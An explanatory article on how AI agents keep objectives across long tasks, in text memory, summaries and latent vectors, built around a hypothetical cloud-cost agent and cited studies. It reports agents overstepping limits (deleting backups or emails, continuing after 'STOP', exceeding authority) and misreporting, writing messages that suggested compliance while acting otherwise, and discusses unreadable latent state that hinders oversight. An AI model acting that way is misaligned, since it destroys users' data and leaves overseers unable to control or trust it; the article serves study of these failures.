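# Text memory and latent state as carriers of an AI agent's objectives

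## What does it mean for an agent to carry an objective?

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards an outcome by taking a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, and adjusting to the results. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text. When an agent works for hours or days, something has to keep its thousandth action directed at the same outcome as its first.

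An agent's objective is the outcome or constraint that steers its choices over many steps. It may come from a user, or the agent may acquire it along the way. Most language-model agents keep the objective in text memory, which consists of transcripts, summaries, notes and files that are fed back into the model. Other designs carry information forward as latent state, which consists of vectors (lists of numbers) inside or beside the network. The difference matters for supervision because an engineer can read and change a line in a notes file, but has to run experiments to find out how a vector of several thousand numbers affects the agent's behaviour.

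### What survives a model call

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments of roughly four characters each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a typical book at about 670,000 tokens, while the context window of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, holds at most 128,000 at a time. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that represents it. Each layer then transforms these vectors, and the intermediate results are called activations. The weights, usually billions of numbers set during training, determine each transformation and do not change in ordinary use. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

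A call is one such run on a given input. The usual notation is p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), where x is the input, y the continuation and θ the weights. The formula has no term for earlier calls, so what the model computed in them affects the present output only if some of it is in x. Servers often cache activations to save time, but ordinarily the same text and weights would produce those activations again, so the cache adds no information.

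Commercial services work this way too. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. The developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, which means the history the model receives may be invented. A feature still in beta lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation between requests, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last use.

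Continuity therefore comes from the harness, the program that assembles the input, calls the model, carries out the action it specifies, appends the result and calls the model again. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic's engineers write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* addresses this with a log of events stored outside both the model and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so the job can continue even if every running process has stopped.

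However, an objective stored in a file can steer the agent only if a model call reads that file. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes rule files, which the agent's software inserts in full before work starts, from ordinary files, which enter the context only when the agent opens them.

### A cloud bill and a ban on deleting backups

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on cloud computing. On Monday an engineer instructs an agent to cut the bill by 20% over the next several days without deleting any backups. The agent switches off idle machines that day, which saves $12,000 a month. On Tuesday it moves some work to smaller machines and saves another $3,000. On Wednesday, when it still needs to save $5,000, it finds a set of disk snapshots that cost $6,000 a month. Deleting them would meet the target, but they are the only backups of the customer database, which isn't clear from their file names.

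To finish the task correctly, the agent has to retain from Monday both the target and the baseline, because 20% of Wednesday's $85,000 bill is a different amount from 20% of the original bill. It also needs the ban on deleting backups, what it learned on Monday about the snapshots' contents, and a record of the savings already made, without which it may count those savings twice.

Now suppose the agent deletes the snapshots. This could have several causes, each needing a different repair. The agent may have lost the ban, which was part of its objective. It may have kept the ban but mistakenly believed that the snapshots were scratch data. It may have been following a plan, a sequence of intended future actions, made on Monday morning before it had looked inside the snapshots. An agent can hold a plan without storing the objective the plan serves. Finally, training may have fixed a disposition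 in the model's weights, in this case a general readiness to clear out old files.

### Telling an objective from a plan, a belief and a disposition

Whether language models have goals in any deep sense is disputed, but testing requires only a modest sense. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offers one, proposing that in some contexts these models have beliefs and goals in the way that a robot's motion planner does. Testing for goals in this sense means changing one thing and watching what the agent does.

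The crudest change is to replace the agent's whole memory. For example, a researcher could give the cost-cutting agent the memory of an agent that an engineer told to make the company's website as fast as possible. An objective held in memory should then change, along with the plan and the beliefs about the company's systems, but a disposition should stay because the weights are the same.

Smaller edits pull the rest apart:

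- To test for an objective, lower the target in memory from 20% to 10%. The agent has already saved 15%, so it should stop, even though unfinished steps remain on its list. If it carries on, the list was steering it.
- To test for a plan, block the next step. An agent with the target in force looks for another saving, while one that has only the list gets stuck or skips ahead.
- To test for a belief, add the fact that the snapshots are the only copies of the customer database. If the ban is in force, the agent now leaves them alone and the target stays where it was.
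- To test for a disposition, clear the memory and assign an unrelated job. A readiness to delete old files should show up again, and should change only when someone replaces or retrains the model.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied this kind of analysis to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a maze-like grid to a goal square with the full grid in view. They trained probes, simple models that predict a labelled fact from a network's activations, to reconstruct the map that the model was working from. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many moves that seemed to show the model failing to pursue its goal came from mistaken beliefs about the grid. Another decoder predicted the model's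 next move correctly in 66% of cases, against 25% by chance, but predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only about 7%. The decoder therefore found some trace of a plan, though mostly a short one.

In the same experiments, the agent also showed what looks like a disposition. When the researchers placed a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. They did not trace this tendency to the weights, and they could not change the agent's behaviour by editing activations at single layers, so the decoded maps are stronger evidence of what the activations contain than of what drives the agent.

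In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran fifty agents on simulated social platforms, each with a written persona and a memory it wrote itself. They then swapped either the personas or the full memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and twenty others. On a battery of personality measures, either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor, with memory moving it slightly farther than persona. All the agents ran on the same weights, so the difference between donor and recipient lay entirely in text. The two effects add up to more than 100% because a persona shapes what its agent writes in memory, so they overlap. However, the agents had no assigned task, and every swap involved the same authoritarian agent. The result is good evidence that accumulated text can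 change how an agent behaves, but only indirect evidence about objectives.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through a series of shopping, travel and search tasks but kept the history. Without an inherited history, a larger Qwen model mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than a smaller one. After it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Summarising the history before the handover reduced the effect. This complicates the test for dispositions, because a habit that seems to belong to the weights may come from the transcript. The test therefore requires removing the transcript as well as changing the model.

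Transcripts can also work against the stated objective. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses an agent's action as a<sub>t</sub> = π(o<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>, Q), where π is the policy, o<sub>t</sub> the current observation, m<sub>t</sub> the retrieved memory and Q the task specification. Q is a separate input in the formula, but in a language-model agent Q and m<sub>t</sub> are both text in the same context window, and they can favor different actions.

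*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose instructions conflicted with their transcripts in a simulated trading job. Each model spent fifteen steps maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the opening instruction to demand low emissions and left the transcript unchanged. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode, consistently failed to take up the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with reasoning mostly did. Messages in the simulation also pushed against whichever goal was active, so the old transcript was not the only pressure, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, some of them were pursuing a goal other than the one in their instructions. The *Technical Report* (2025) that introduced the trading setup defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal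 over time.

### Text, latent state and weights

Memory, broadly defined, includes more than notes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define it as any persistent state written during training or use that the model can later address and that reliably influences its output. Hu and colleagues classify memory by what carries it: discrete units such as text, the model's parameters (its weights), or latent representations. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes latent memory as experience kept in activation space, without changing any parameters. Every call produces activations, but they carry memory only when some mechanism passes them to a later step. Recurrent networks do this by updating a hidden state with each new input.

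For the cloud-bill agent the carriers would hold roughly the following.

| What Wednesday needs | Text | Latent state | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 20% from $100,000 | A line in the instruction or the notes | A pattern of values passed on from Tuesday's last step | At most a general tendency to economise |
| Delete no backups | A line in a rule file | A pattern that makes deletion less likely | A trained reluctance to destroy data |
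| These snapshots are backups | An entry in Monday's inventory | A pattern linked to those particular disks | General knowledge that snapshots often serve as backups |
| Remaining steps | A to-do list | Activations that predict the next actions | Habits about how such jobs usually go |

The weights column is vague because the model's weights cannot contain this company's figures unless somebody retrains it between Monday and Wednesday. The weights can still mask the loss of an instruction stored elsewhere. A model trained to strongly avoid destroying data will spare the backups even after the ban has dropped out of its notes, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that the instruction survived. Removing the ban in a test copy would show whether the ban or the training was protecting the backups.

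According to *MAPLE* (2026), most production systems combine several carriers. In its example, a user's preference for code samples over prose can be stored as a sentence in a database, in a fine-tuned part of the model, or in hidden states that usually vanish when the session ends.

### Readable memory and inspectable objectives

Memory is *readable* if a person can read its contents without special decoding. An objective is *inspectable* if a reader with access to the memory can identify it correctly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says one strength of external memory is that governance mechanisms can inspect and constrain it. That access makes the memory readable, but a reader may still misidentify the objective.

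Suppose the agent's notes on Wednesday consist of one line: "Finish storage clean-up, then report 20% saving." Any engineer can read the line, but it fits an agent that still respects the ban on deleting backups, an agent that has lost the ban, and an agent whose goal is now to report the figure rather than achieve it. Menon and colleagues observed a mild case of this in real agents. Under a looser version of their instructions, agents often wrote messages that suggested they were following the assigned goal while their investments departed from it. Stating that the whole budget counted, including existing holdings, fixed this in GPT-5-mini, so the ambiguous instruction was part of the cause. How often text memory reveals the objective an agent is acting on is an empirical question.

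It may also be impossible for any record to settle what an agent's objective is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many different ways of attributing beliefs and goals can give the same predictions in the situations people care about, and that there may be no fact about which one is right. This is tolerable for the cloud-bill agent because the engineer only needs to know whether the ban is in force, and can find out by offering a test copy of the agent some tempting snapshots.

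Text logs are not always fully readable, either. In an example response in Anthropic's documentation, the block for the model's reasoning contains an empty text field and an encoded signature. The text field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. During tool use, the developer must send such blocks back unchanged.

Conversely, an objective in an unreadable vector could be inspected if a probe identified it reliably. Arghal and colleagues' probes usually placed the goal square within two cells of its true position, but the researchers had already given the agent that goal in its prompt. Identifying an objective that nobody had supplied would be a harder test.

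## How do language-model agents carry an objective in text?

A language-model agent keeps following its objective only while the harness includes that objective, in some wording, in the input of each call to the model. Engineers call this input the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The loop runs as follows for the agent that has to cut a cloud bill without deleting backups.

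| Step | What happens | What becomes of "delete no backups" |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | The harness inserts standing text, including any rule files | Verbatim copy, if the engineer put the ban there |
| User request | The harness adds the engineer's message from Monday | Verbatim copy |
| Call | The model writes its reasoning and a command, such as one to list all disks | Possible paraphrase in the reasoning |
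| Tool result | The harness runs the command and collects the output | No copy, since a list of disks contains no rules |
| Appended transcript | The harness adds the command and output to the end and sends everything again | Verbatim copy, further from the end each time |
| Compaction | Near the context limit, a model writes a summary and the harness discards the rest | Paraphrase or loss |
| Notes | The agent writes its progress to a file | Paraphrase or omission |
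| Retrieval | The agent or harness searches the notes and adds what it finds | A copy, if the search finds the right note |
| Next call | The model receives whatever text remains | In force only if an earlier step preserved it |

For each token, every layer of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to draw information from that token when processing later ones. Servers save time by storing these vectors in the KV cache. A server can normally discard the cache and rebuild it from the text, which is harder with some other kinds of latent state.

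Some methods shrink the cache by discarding entries for tokens that seem unimportant. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from compaction, in which the model itself writes the shorter version and selects what to keep.

### Two compactions of the cloud-bill job

Harnesses usually start compaction when the context is 90–95% full. Commonly, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work, then opens a fresh context with the system instruction, the summary and a request to continue. Instead of a summary, some services return an encoded item that people cannot read. Whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

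Suppose the engineer typed the ban into Monday's request and never put it in a rule file. On Monday evening the context fills up, and the model writes this summary:

> Goal: cut the monthly cloud bill by 20% from $100,000. Do not delete any backups. Saved so far: $12,000, from idle machines. The vol-7 snapshots are the only copies of the customer database. Next: move work to smaller machines.

The agent spends Tuesday resizing machines, a job on which the ban has no bearing. That evening the context fills up again:

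> Goal: cut the monthly cloud bill by $20,000. Saved so far: $15,000. Next: find another $5,000. Not yet reviewed: vol-7 snapshots, $6,000 a month.

Every figure in the second summary is correct, but it no longer includes the ban or the fact that made the ban apply to these snapshots. The model can't check Monday's request, because the first compaction removed it. On Wednesday, deleting the snapshots looks like an easy way to finish.

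Salle and colleagues suggest why a summary is more likely to lose a ban than a record of progress. A model writing a summary favours the information it needs to continue, and it can continue without a constraint, though not correctly. Progress can also be recovered from other sources. The agent can check the cloud account to see which machines it switched off, but the account has no record of what the engineer told it not to do.

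### How often do summaries lose instructions?

Salle and colleagues measured such losses on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has six hours to rebuild an existing program without its source code. The opening message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

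Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. These differences may explain part of the rise in omissions over a run. At the lowest compaction threshold, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude about 5, so the later averages probably come mostly from Codex. The missing rules did not make the agents start cheating, since those that cheated had begun before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

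Benchmark scores would not have shown the loss. Forcing compaction at anything from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, since the agents could reread their own files to see what they were building.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had given. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch, which would include a ban on deleting backups.

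At least one documented case comes from outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Her screenshots show the agent running further commands after she had written "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

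The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this diagnosis to Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed something. A lost instruction also cannot by itself explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop.

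*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a similar job. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, which came at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told it to continue, without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. The agent therefore broke the instruction in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted it, compared with 8% where the summary kept it. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so having the instruction in context reduced deletions but did not eliminate them.

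Wang and colleagues planted constraints in long transcripts, and the compactors they tested retained only 17% of them on average. In one setting, retention reached about 90% when the transcript was 10,000 tokens long and fell as it grew towards 100,000. Stating the constraint late in the session, repeating it and marking it as important all improved retention, though marking it raised one compactor's rate only from 24% to 38%.

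The 17% may be so far below the 81% in real sessions partly because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models and, in two of their three settings, stitched the transcripts together from separate conversations. The 81% comes from people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Stitching can't explain the whole gap, because no compactor retained more than 29% of the constraints that Wang and colleagues took from real GitHub issues and left in their original transcripts.

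In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model complied while the rule was still in its context. After compaction replaced the earlier context with a summary, the models complied in 30% of episodes. To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted the rule and never when Chen restored it.

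The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the main test, where it summarised its own history, but it broke rules in 53% of runs on company rules when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek-V4. Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, and raising it from 15 to 300 words cut violations from 28% to 7%, so the 30% figure does not predict the violation rate for every product.

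Chen's results also show how training can hide the loss of a rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for norms such as not leaking secrets, which models tend to respect without instruction. The increase also depended on where the rule was. It was 50 points for rules in a user message, 45 for those in a memory entry, and zero for those in the system message, which the harness exempted from compaction.

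### Getting the instruction back into the context

The cloud-bill agent could save the ban to a file before the context fills up. The ban must then be brought back into the context, and agents seldom do this unprompted. In a small evaluation in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents almost never consulted a memory store on their own, and their summaries lost every planted fact at the first compaction. A harness that inserted the facts at the relevant moment delivered all ten through 138 compactions.

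Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy for constraints. A small model reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of constraints, which the harness appends to every summary. The list captured over 90% of the planted constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. In the example, the ban would return on Wednesday even if Tuesday's summary left it out. The list would not restore the discovery that the vol-7 snapshots are backups, because that came from a tool result, not the engineer.

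### What text carries badly

An agent may treat an instruction as less binding when it reads it among old notes, even if the wording is unchanged. "Do not delete any backups" could be an absolute rule or a preference, and the model has to infer which. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), agents met 10 of 19 constraints when they received retrieved notes unchanged, 8 of 20 when they received a summary of key points, and 18 of 19 when they received the notes as standing instructions that remained in force. On harder scenarios, the gap between standing instructions and the summary was smaller, at 15 of 19 against 12 of 18.

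Instructions can also lose force over a conversation that is never compacted. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always obeyed instructions to include something in its replies. Each reply that includes a required item, such as a status line, gives the model another example to follow, but obeying a prohibition adds no such example to the conversation.

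Text memory can also lose the reason for an instruction. Suppose the engineer banned deletions because a failed update had destroyed customer records the month before. An agent that knows this can work out that moving backups to cheaper storage is probably acceptable, while replacing last month's copies with today's is not. It couldn't work out either from the ban alone. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested three off-the-shelf memory systems, based on running summaries, extracted facts and retrieval, and all three lost the source behind a conclusion that a later session needed. The fact-extraction system also added to each memory an average of 38 numbers that did not appear in the original session. A small model wrote all these memories, and a stronger one might preserve more. A rewritten memory can also keep a claim but drop the limits on its use, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon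 LLM Agents* (2026) reports in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

The model also has to infer what the engineer never wrote down, such as that the website must stay up or that a disk snapshot counts as a backup. Unless it records these inferences, it must make them again after each compaction, perhaps with different results. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses the term binding drift for this kind of failure, in which the goal and the object it concerns are both in the text but the model fails to connect them. For example, the model might keep the ban but treat the snapshots as scratch data. In commitment drift, the goal itself is missing from later contexts, as it was after Tuesday's summary. Restating the ban repairs commitment drift but may not help with binding drift.

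### Measurements of goal drift

Researchers have also measured how well agents keep to a goal that stays in the context throughout. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the proposed measures as early and non-standardised, and notes that drift is hard to tell from acceptable adaptation.

The 2025 *Technical Report* tested four models, now well out of date, in a trading simulation. Its drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how much less an agent invests in line with its goal than an agent under no pressure does. Agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over thirty steps of news and emails urging lower emissions. More emphatic wording reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, agents pursued a temporary goal first and then had to return to the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly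 after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

To test whether the models drifted because the goal was too far back in the text, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply for nearly every model. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies. These results suggest that the models drifted more because they imitated their own earlier behaviour than because they lost track of a distant instruction, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

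Newer models resist drift better, though not always. Menon and colleagues found essentially no drift over thirty steps of similar pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o-mini. But when those models took over a thirty-step transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered in a second simulation, where they decided the order of patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levels off, and that reminders of the goal lower the level at which it settles.

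Results are similar for much longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, with several compactions. Goal retention was between 96% and 100% over full runs. On the largest tasks it stayed at 94% or above, and any dips came in the first quarter of a run. When agents strayed, they left their plan or broke a rule about how to work, but they did not abandon the game. In the last quarter of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's goal retention stayed at 100% while its adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4%, mostly because it was doing work approved after it had written the plan. An agent can see what it is building from the half-built game on disk, so it is easier to retain a goal in this kind of job than to retain a ban.

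Limits on an agent's authority seem more fragile, and agents tend to violate them repeatedly on the same tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times. Three models overstepped their authority in more than half of all runs. For these models, tasks with at least one violation had violations in 83–86% of their runs on average.

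## How do networks carry state in vectors?

In the cloud-bill example, the ban on deleting backups disappeared because a summary left out one sentence. A network that carries the ban as latent state can also lose it, but the loss would occur in calculations on vectors, so an engineer reading the logs would not see it.

Each design below computes a new state from the old state and the latest input: s<sub>t</sub> = F(s<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>). The designs differ in the function F, how large the state can grow, and whether the model produces text alongside it. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such vectors machine-native because their individual numbers don't correspond simply to anything a person would recognise. An engineer therefore can't expect to find one number that stands for "delete no backups".

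### Recurrent networks

The best-known recurrent network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s. It consists of cells that each hold one number, c<sub>t</sub>, and update it as follows:

c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> z<sub>t</sub>

h<sub>t</sub> = o<sub>t</sub> tanh(c<sub>t</sub>)

Here z<sub>t</sub> is a candidate for storage, which the network computes from the new input and its own previous output. The network also computes three gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the same two sources. The forget gate f<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network.

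The forget gate was added later, as *xLSTM* (2024) recounts. In the older formula, given in *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), the cell adds each gated input to what it already holds. This design addresses a training problem. A network learns to store something early only if the training signal can travel back from the step where the information was useful. In a plain recurrent network, each step multiplies that signal by some factor, and over a long gap it usually shrinks to almost nothing. Addition keeps the factor at about 1. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), this lets the network learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

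A forget gate makes room for new information, but the loss from a gate value even slightly below 1 compounds at each step. If a cell stores part of the ban on Monday and its forget gate then stays at 0.99, half the stored value is gone after 69 steps and about 0.004% remains after 1,000. At 0.999, about 37% remains after 1,000 steps. The ban can last until Wednesday only if training has produced gates that stay very close to 1 throughout a long run of inputs unrelated to backups.

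The network computes this state at every step using weights fixed in training, and neither the engineer nor the harness writes it. The state lasts until the software resets it or shuts down without saving it.

### State-space models

A state-space model also carries a state of fixed size, but with a simpler update:

h<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + B<sub>t</sub> x<sub>t</sub>

y<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t</sub>

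A<sub>t</sub> determines how much of the old state survives, B<sub>t</sub> how the new input enters the state, and C<sub>t</sub> what the layer outputs. In earlier models of this family, such as S4, all three were the same at every step. This made training fast, but a layer could not keep some tokens and ignore others based on their content.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the input. Their model computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token, and the step size determines how much of the old state survives, through A<sub>t</sub> = exp(Δ<sub>t</sub>A). Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, where the state is a single number, this reduces to a gate:

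g<sub>t</sub> = σ(Linear(x<sub>t</sub>))

h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − g<sub>t</sub>) h<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>t</sub> x<sub>t</sub>

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When g<sub>t</sub> is near 0, the token leaves the state almost unchanged, and when it is near 1, the token replaces the state. Gu and Dao consider such resets an advantage because they clear out irrelevant history, but a reset would also erase a ban that still applies.

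Unlike the LSTM's gates, g<sub>t</sub> doesn't depend on the layer's own previous state, so the update is linear in that state and hardware can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Context still affects the gates in higher layers, because their inputs come from layers that have already processed earlier tokens. Mamba-2, a later version, also multiplies the old state by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, according to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025).

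Gu and Dao tested whether this selectivity helps a model keep relevant information. In one task, the model had to copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. Replacing S4's fixed layer with the input-dependent one raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. In another task, the model had to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence. A two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens did this perfectly on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, while no other method they tried worked beyond twice its training length.

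A fixed-size state can therefore preserve an item for a million tokens. But the second task had a vocabulary of only 16 tokens, and training had taught the model exactly what kind of item to keep. The ban on deleting backups is harder to preserve because on Monday it is one instruction among many, and nothing in the text shows that it will matter on Wednesday.

### Memory tokens

A standard transformer carries no state beyond its context window. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, add one without changing the network itself. They split a long text into segments and pass a small set of vectors, called memory tokens, from each segment to the next:

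1. The software places m memory tokens before the segment and m more after it, as though they were the embeddings of words.
2. The transformer processes everything together. The segment's tokens can draw on the memory tokens in front, and the memory tokens at the end can draw on the whole segment.
3. The outputs at the end positions become the memory tokens for the next segment, at both its beginning and its end.

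The memory update is H<sup>mem</sup><sub>τ+1</sub> := H<sup>write</sup><sub>τ</sub>, where τ numbers the segments. Each token in a text-generating transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so memory vectors are needed at both the front and the end of each segment. Those at the front supply information to the segment's tokens, and those at the end collect information from them.

The memory tokens do the same job as the summaries in compaction. If each day of the cloud-bill job were one segment, the ban would have to enter Monday's memory tokens and then survive Tuesday's rewriting, just as it had to survive two summaries. But the engineer could not read the memory tokens to check whether the ban was still there.

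Bulatov and colleagues compared their memory-token model with Transformer-XL, an earlier model that caches hidden states from previous segments. Transformer-XL stores m vectors for each of its N layers, while the memory-token model stores m in total. Both models were tested on copying a sequence, with the source and copy totaling 360 tokens. As the researchers cut the text into more segments, the memory-token model still copied perfectly, but Transformer-XL got worse until it did no better than a model without memory. When they lengthened the text and kept the memory the same size, the memory-token model's accuracy fell gradually beyond 720 tokens. It also did slightly worse than Transformer-XL at looking up values by their keys over five segments.

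The researchers let the training signal travel back through at most four earlier segments. So training directly rewarded the model only for storing information it would need soon, but an objective may have to last for hundreds of segments.

### Cached activations

Each new token adds its keys and values to the KV cache and leaves the earlier entries as they were:

cache<sub>t</sub> = cache<sub>t−1</sub> ∪ {(k<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>)}

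Servers can keep this cache after a call ends and reuse it for the part of the next request that repeats earlier text, a technique *SwiftCache* (2026) calls prefix caching. This especially helps agents, because consecutive requests from one agent share nearly all their text (*TripleKV* (2026)). The server divides the cache into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short code calculated from the block's text and all the text before it. If someone edits Monday's instruction, the hashes of all later blocks change and the server has to recompute those blocks.

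These caches are large. The agent jobs in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) accumulated between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens. For the language model GLM-4.7, that takes 3 to 134 gigabytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token. Servers therefore delete blocks to make room, usually based on how recently or how often requests have used them. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) points out that the server has no information about which agent produced a block or whether that agent will run again. How long a cached instruction lasts therefore depends on how busy the server is, not on how important the instruction is. As long as the text survives, the cache can be recomputed from it, so deletion only causes a delay.

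That is true only if the cached tokens form an unchanged beginning of the new input. *KV-LTM* (2026), which keeps each session's cache as an assistant's long-term memory, calls this prefix-exact reuse. Other systems insert cached pieces into new contexts. The cache can then hold information that the current text doesn't, because above the first layer a token's key and value depend on the tokens that came before it. Suppose the agent writes "vol-7: check before resizing" in its notes on Monday, while the ban is in its context, and the harness stores the cached vectors for that line. If the harness inserts them into Wednesday's context, they may carry traces of the ban even though Wednesday's text does not mention it.

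*AgentKVShift* (2026) expresses the mismatch as a residual, R<sub>K</sub> = K<sub>fresh</sub> − K<sub>reuse</sub>, and defines a matching one for the values. It treats the residual as an error that degrades the output, and tries to correct it while recomputing only a few tokens. The residual also matters to an engineer tracking an objective, because earlier context may affect later behaviour through it.

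### Hidden states that return as input

An ordinary language model uses its top layer's output only to pick the next token. Two recent designs feed that output back into the bottom of the network.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, replace some written tokens with the model's hidden states. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), switches between two modes. In language mode, the model writes tokens as usual. In latent mode, the input at position t is the previous hidden state h<sub>t−1</sub>, which they call a continuous thought, instead of a token's embedding e(x<sub>t</sub>). One marker in the input opens latent mode and another closes it. The researchers tried using a classifier to decide when to end latent mode, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they mostly used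 that.

The researchers taught a GPT-2 model to reason with continuous thoughts in stages, starting with problems whose solutions were written out step by step. At stage k, they replaced the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, with c chosen in advance. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts had to help it predict that text but didn't have to encode the steps they replaced. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contrasts this with CODI, which trains a model's hidden states at certain steps to match those of a model that reasons in text. This links CODI's states more directly to written reasoning, though researchers have still needed separate tests to find out what either kind of state contains.

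Continuous thoughts stay in the context after latent mode ends, so the model can use them when it generates later tokens in the same run. If the harness starts a new call from the transcript alone, they are lost, because they are not in the transcript. An agent that worked out in latent mode why it should not delete the snapshots would have to write the conclusion down before the new call, or work it out again.

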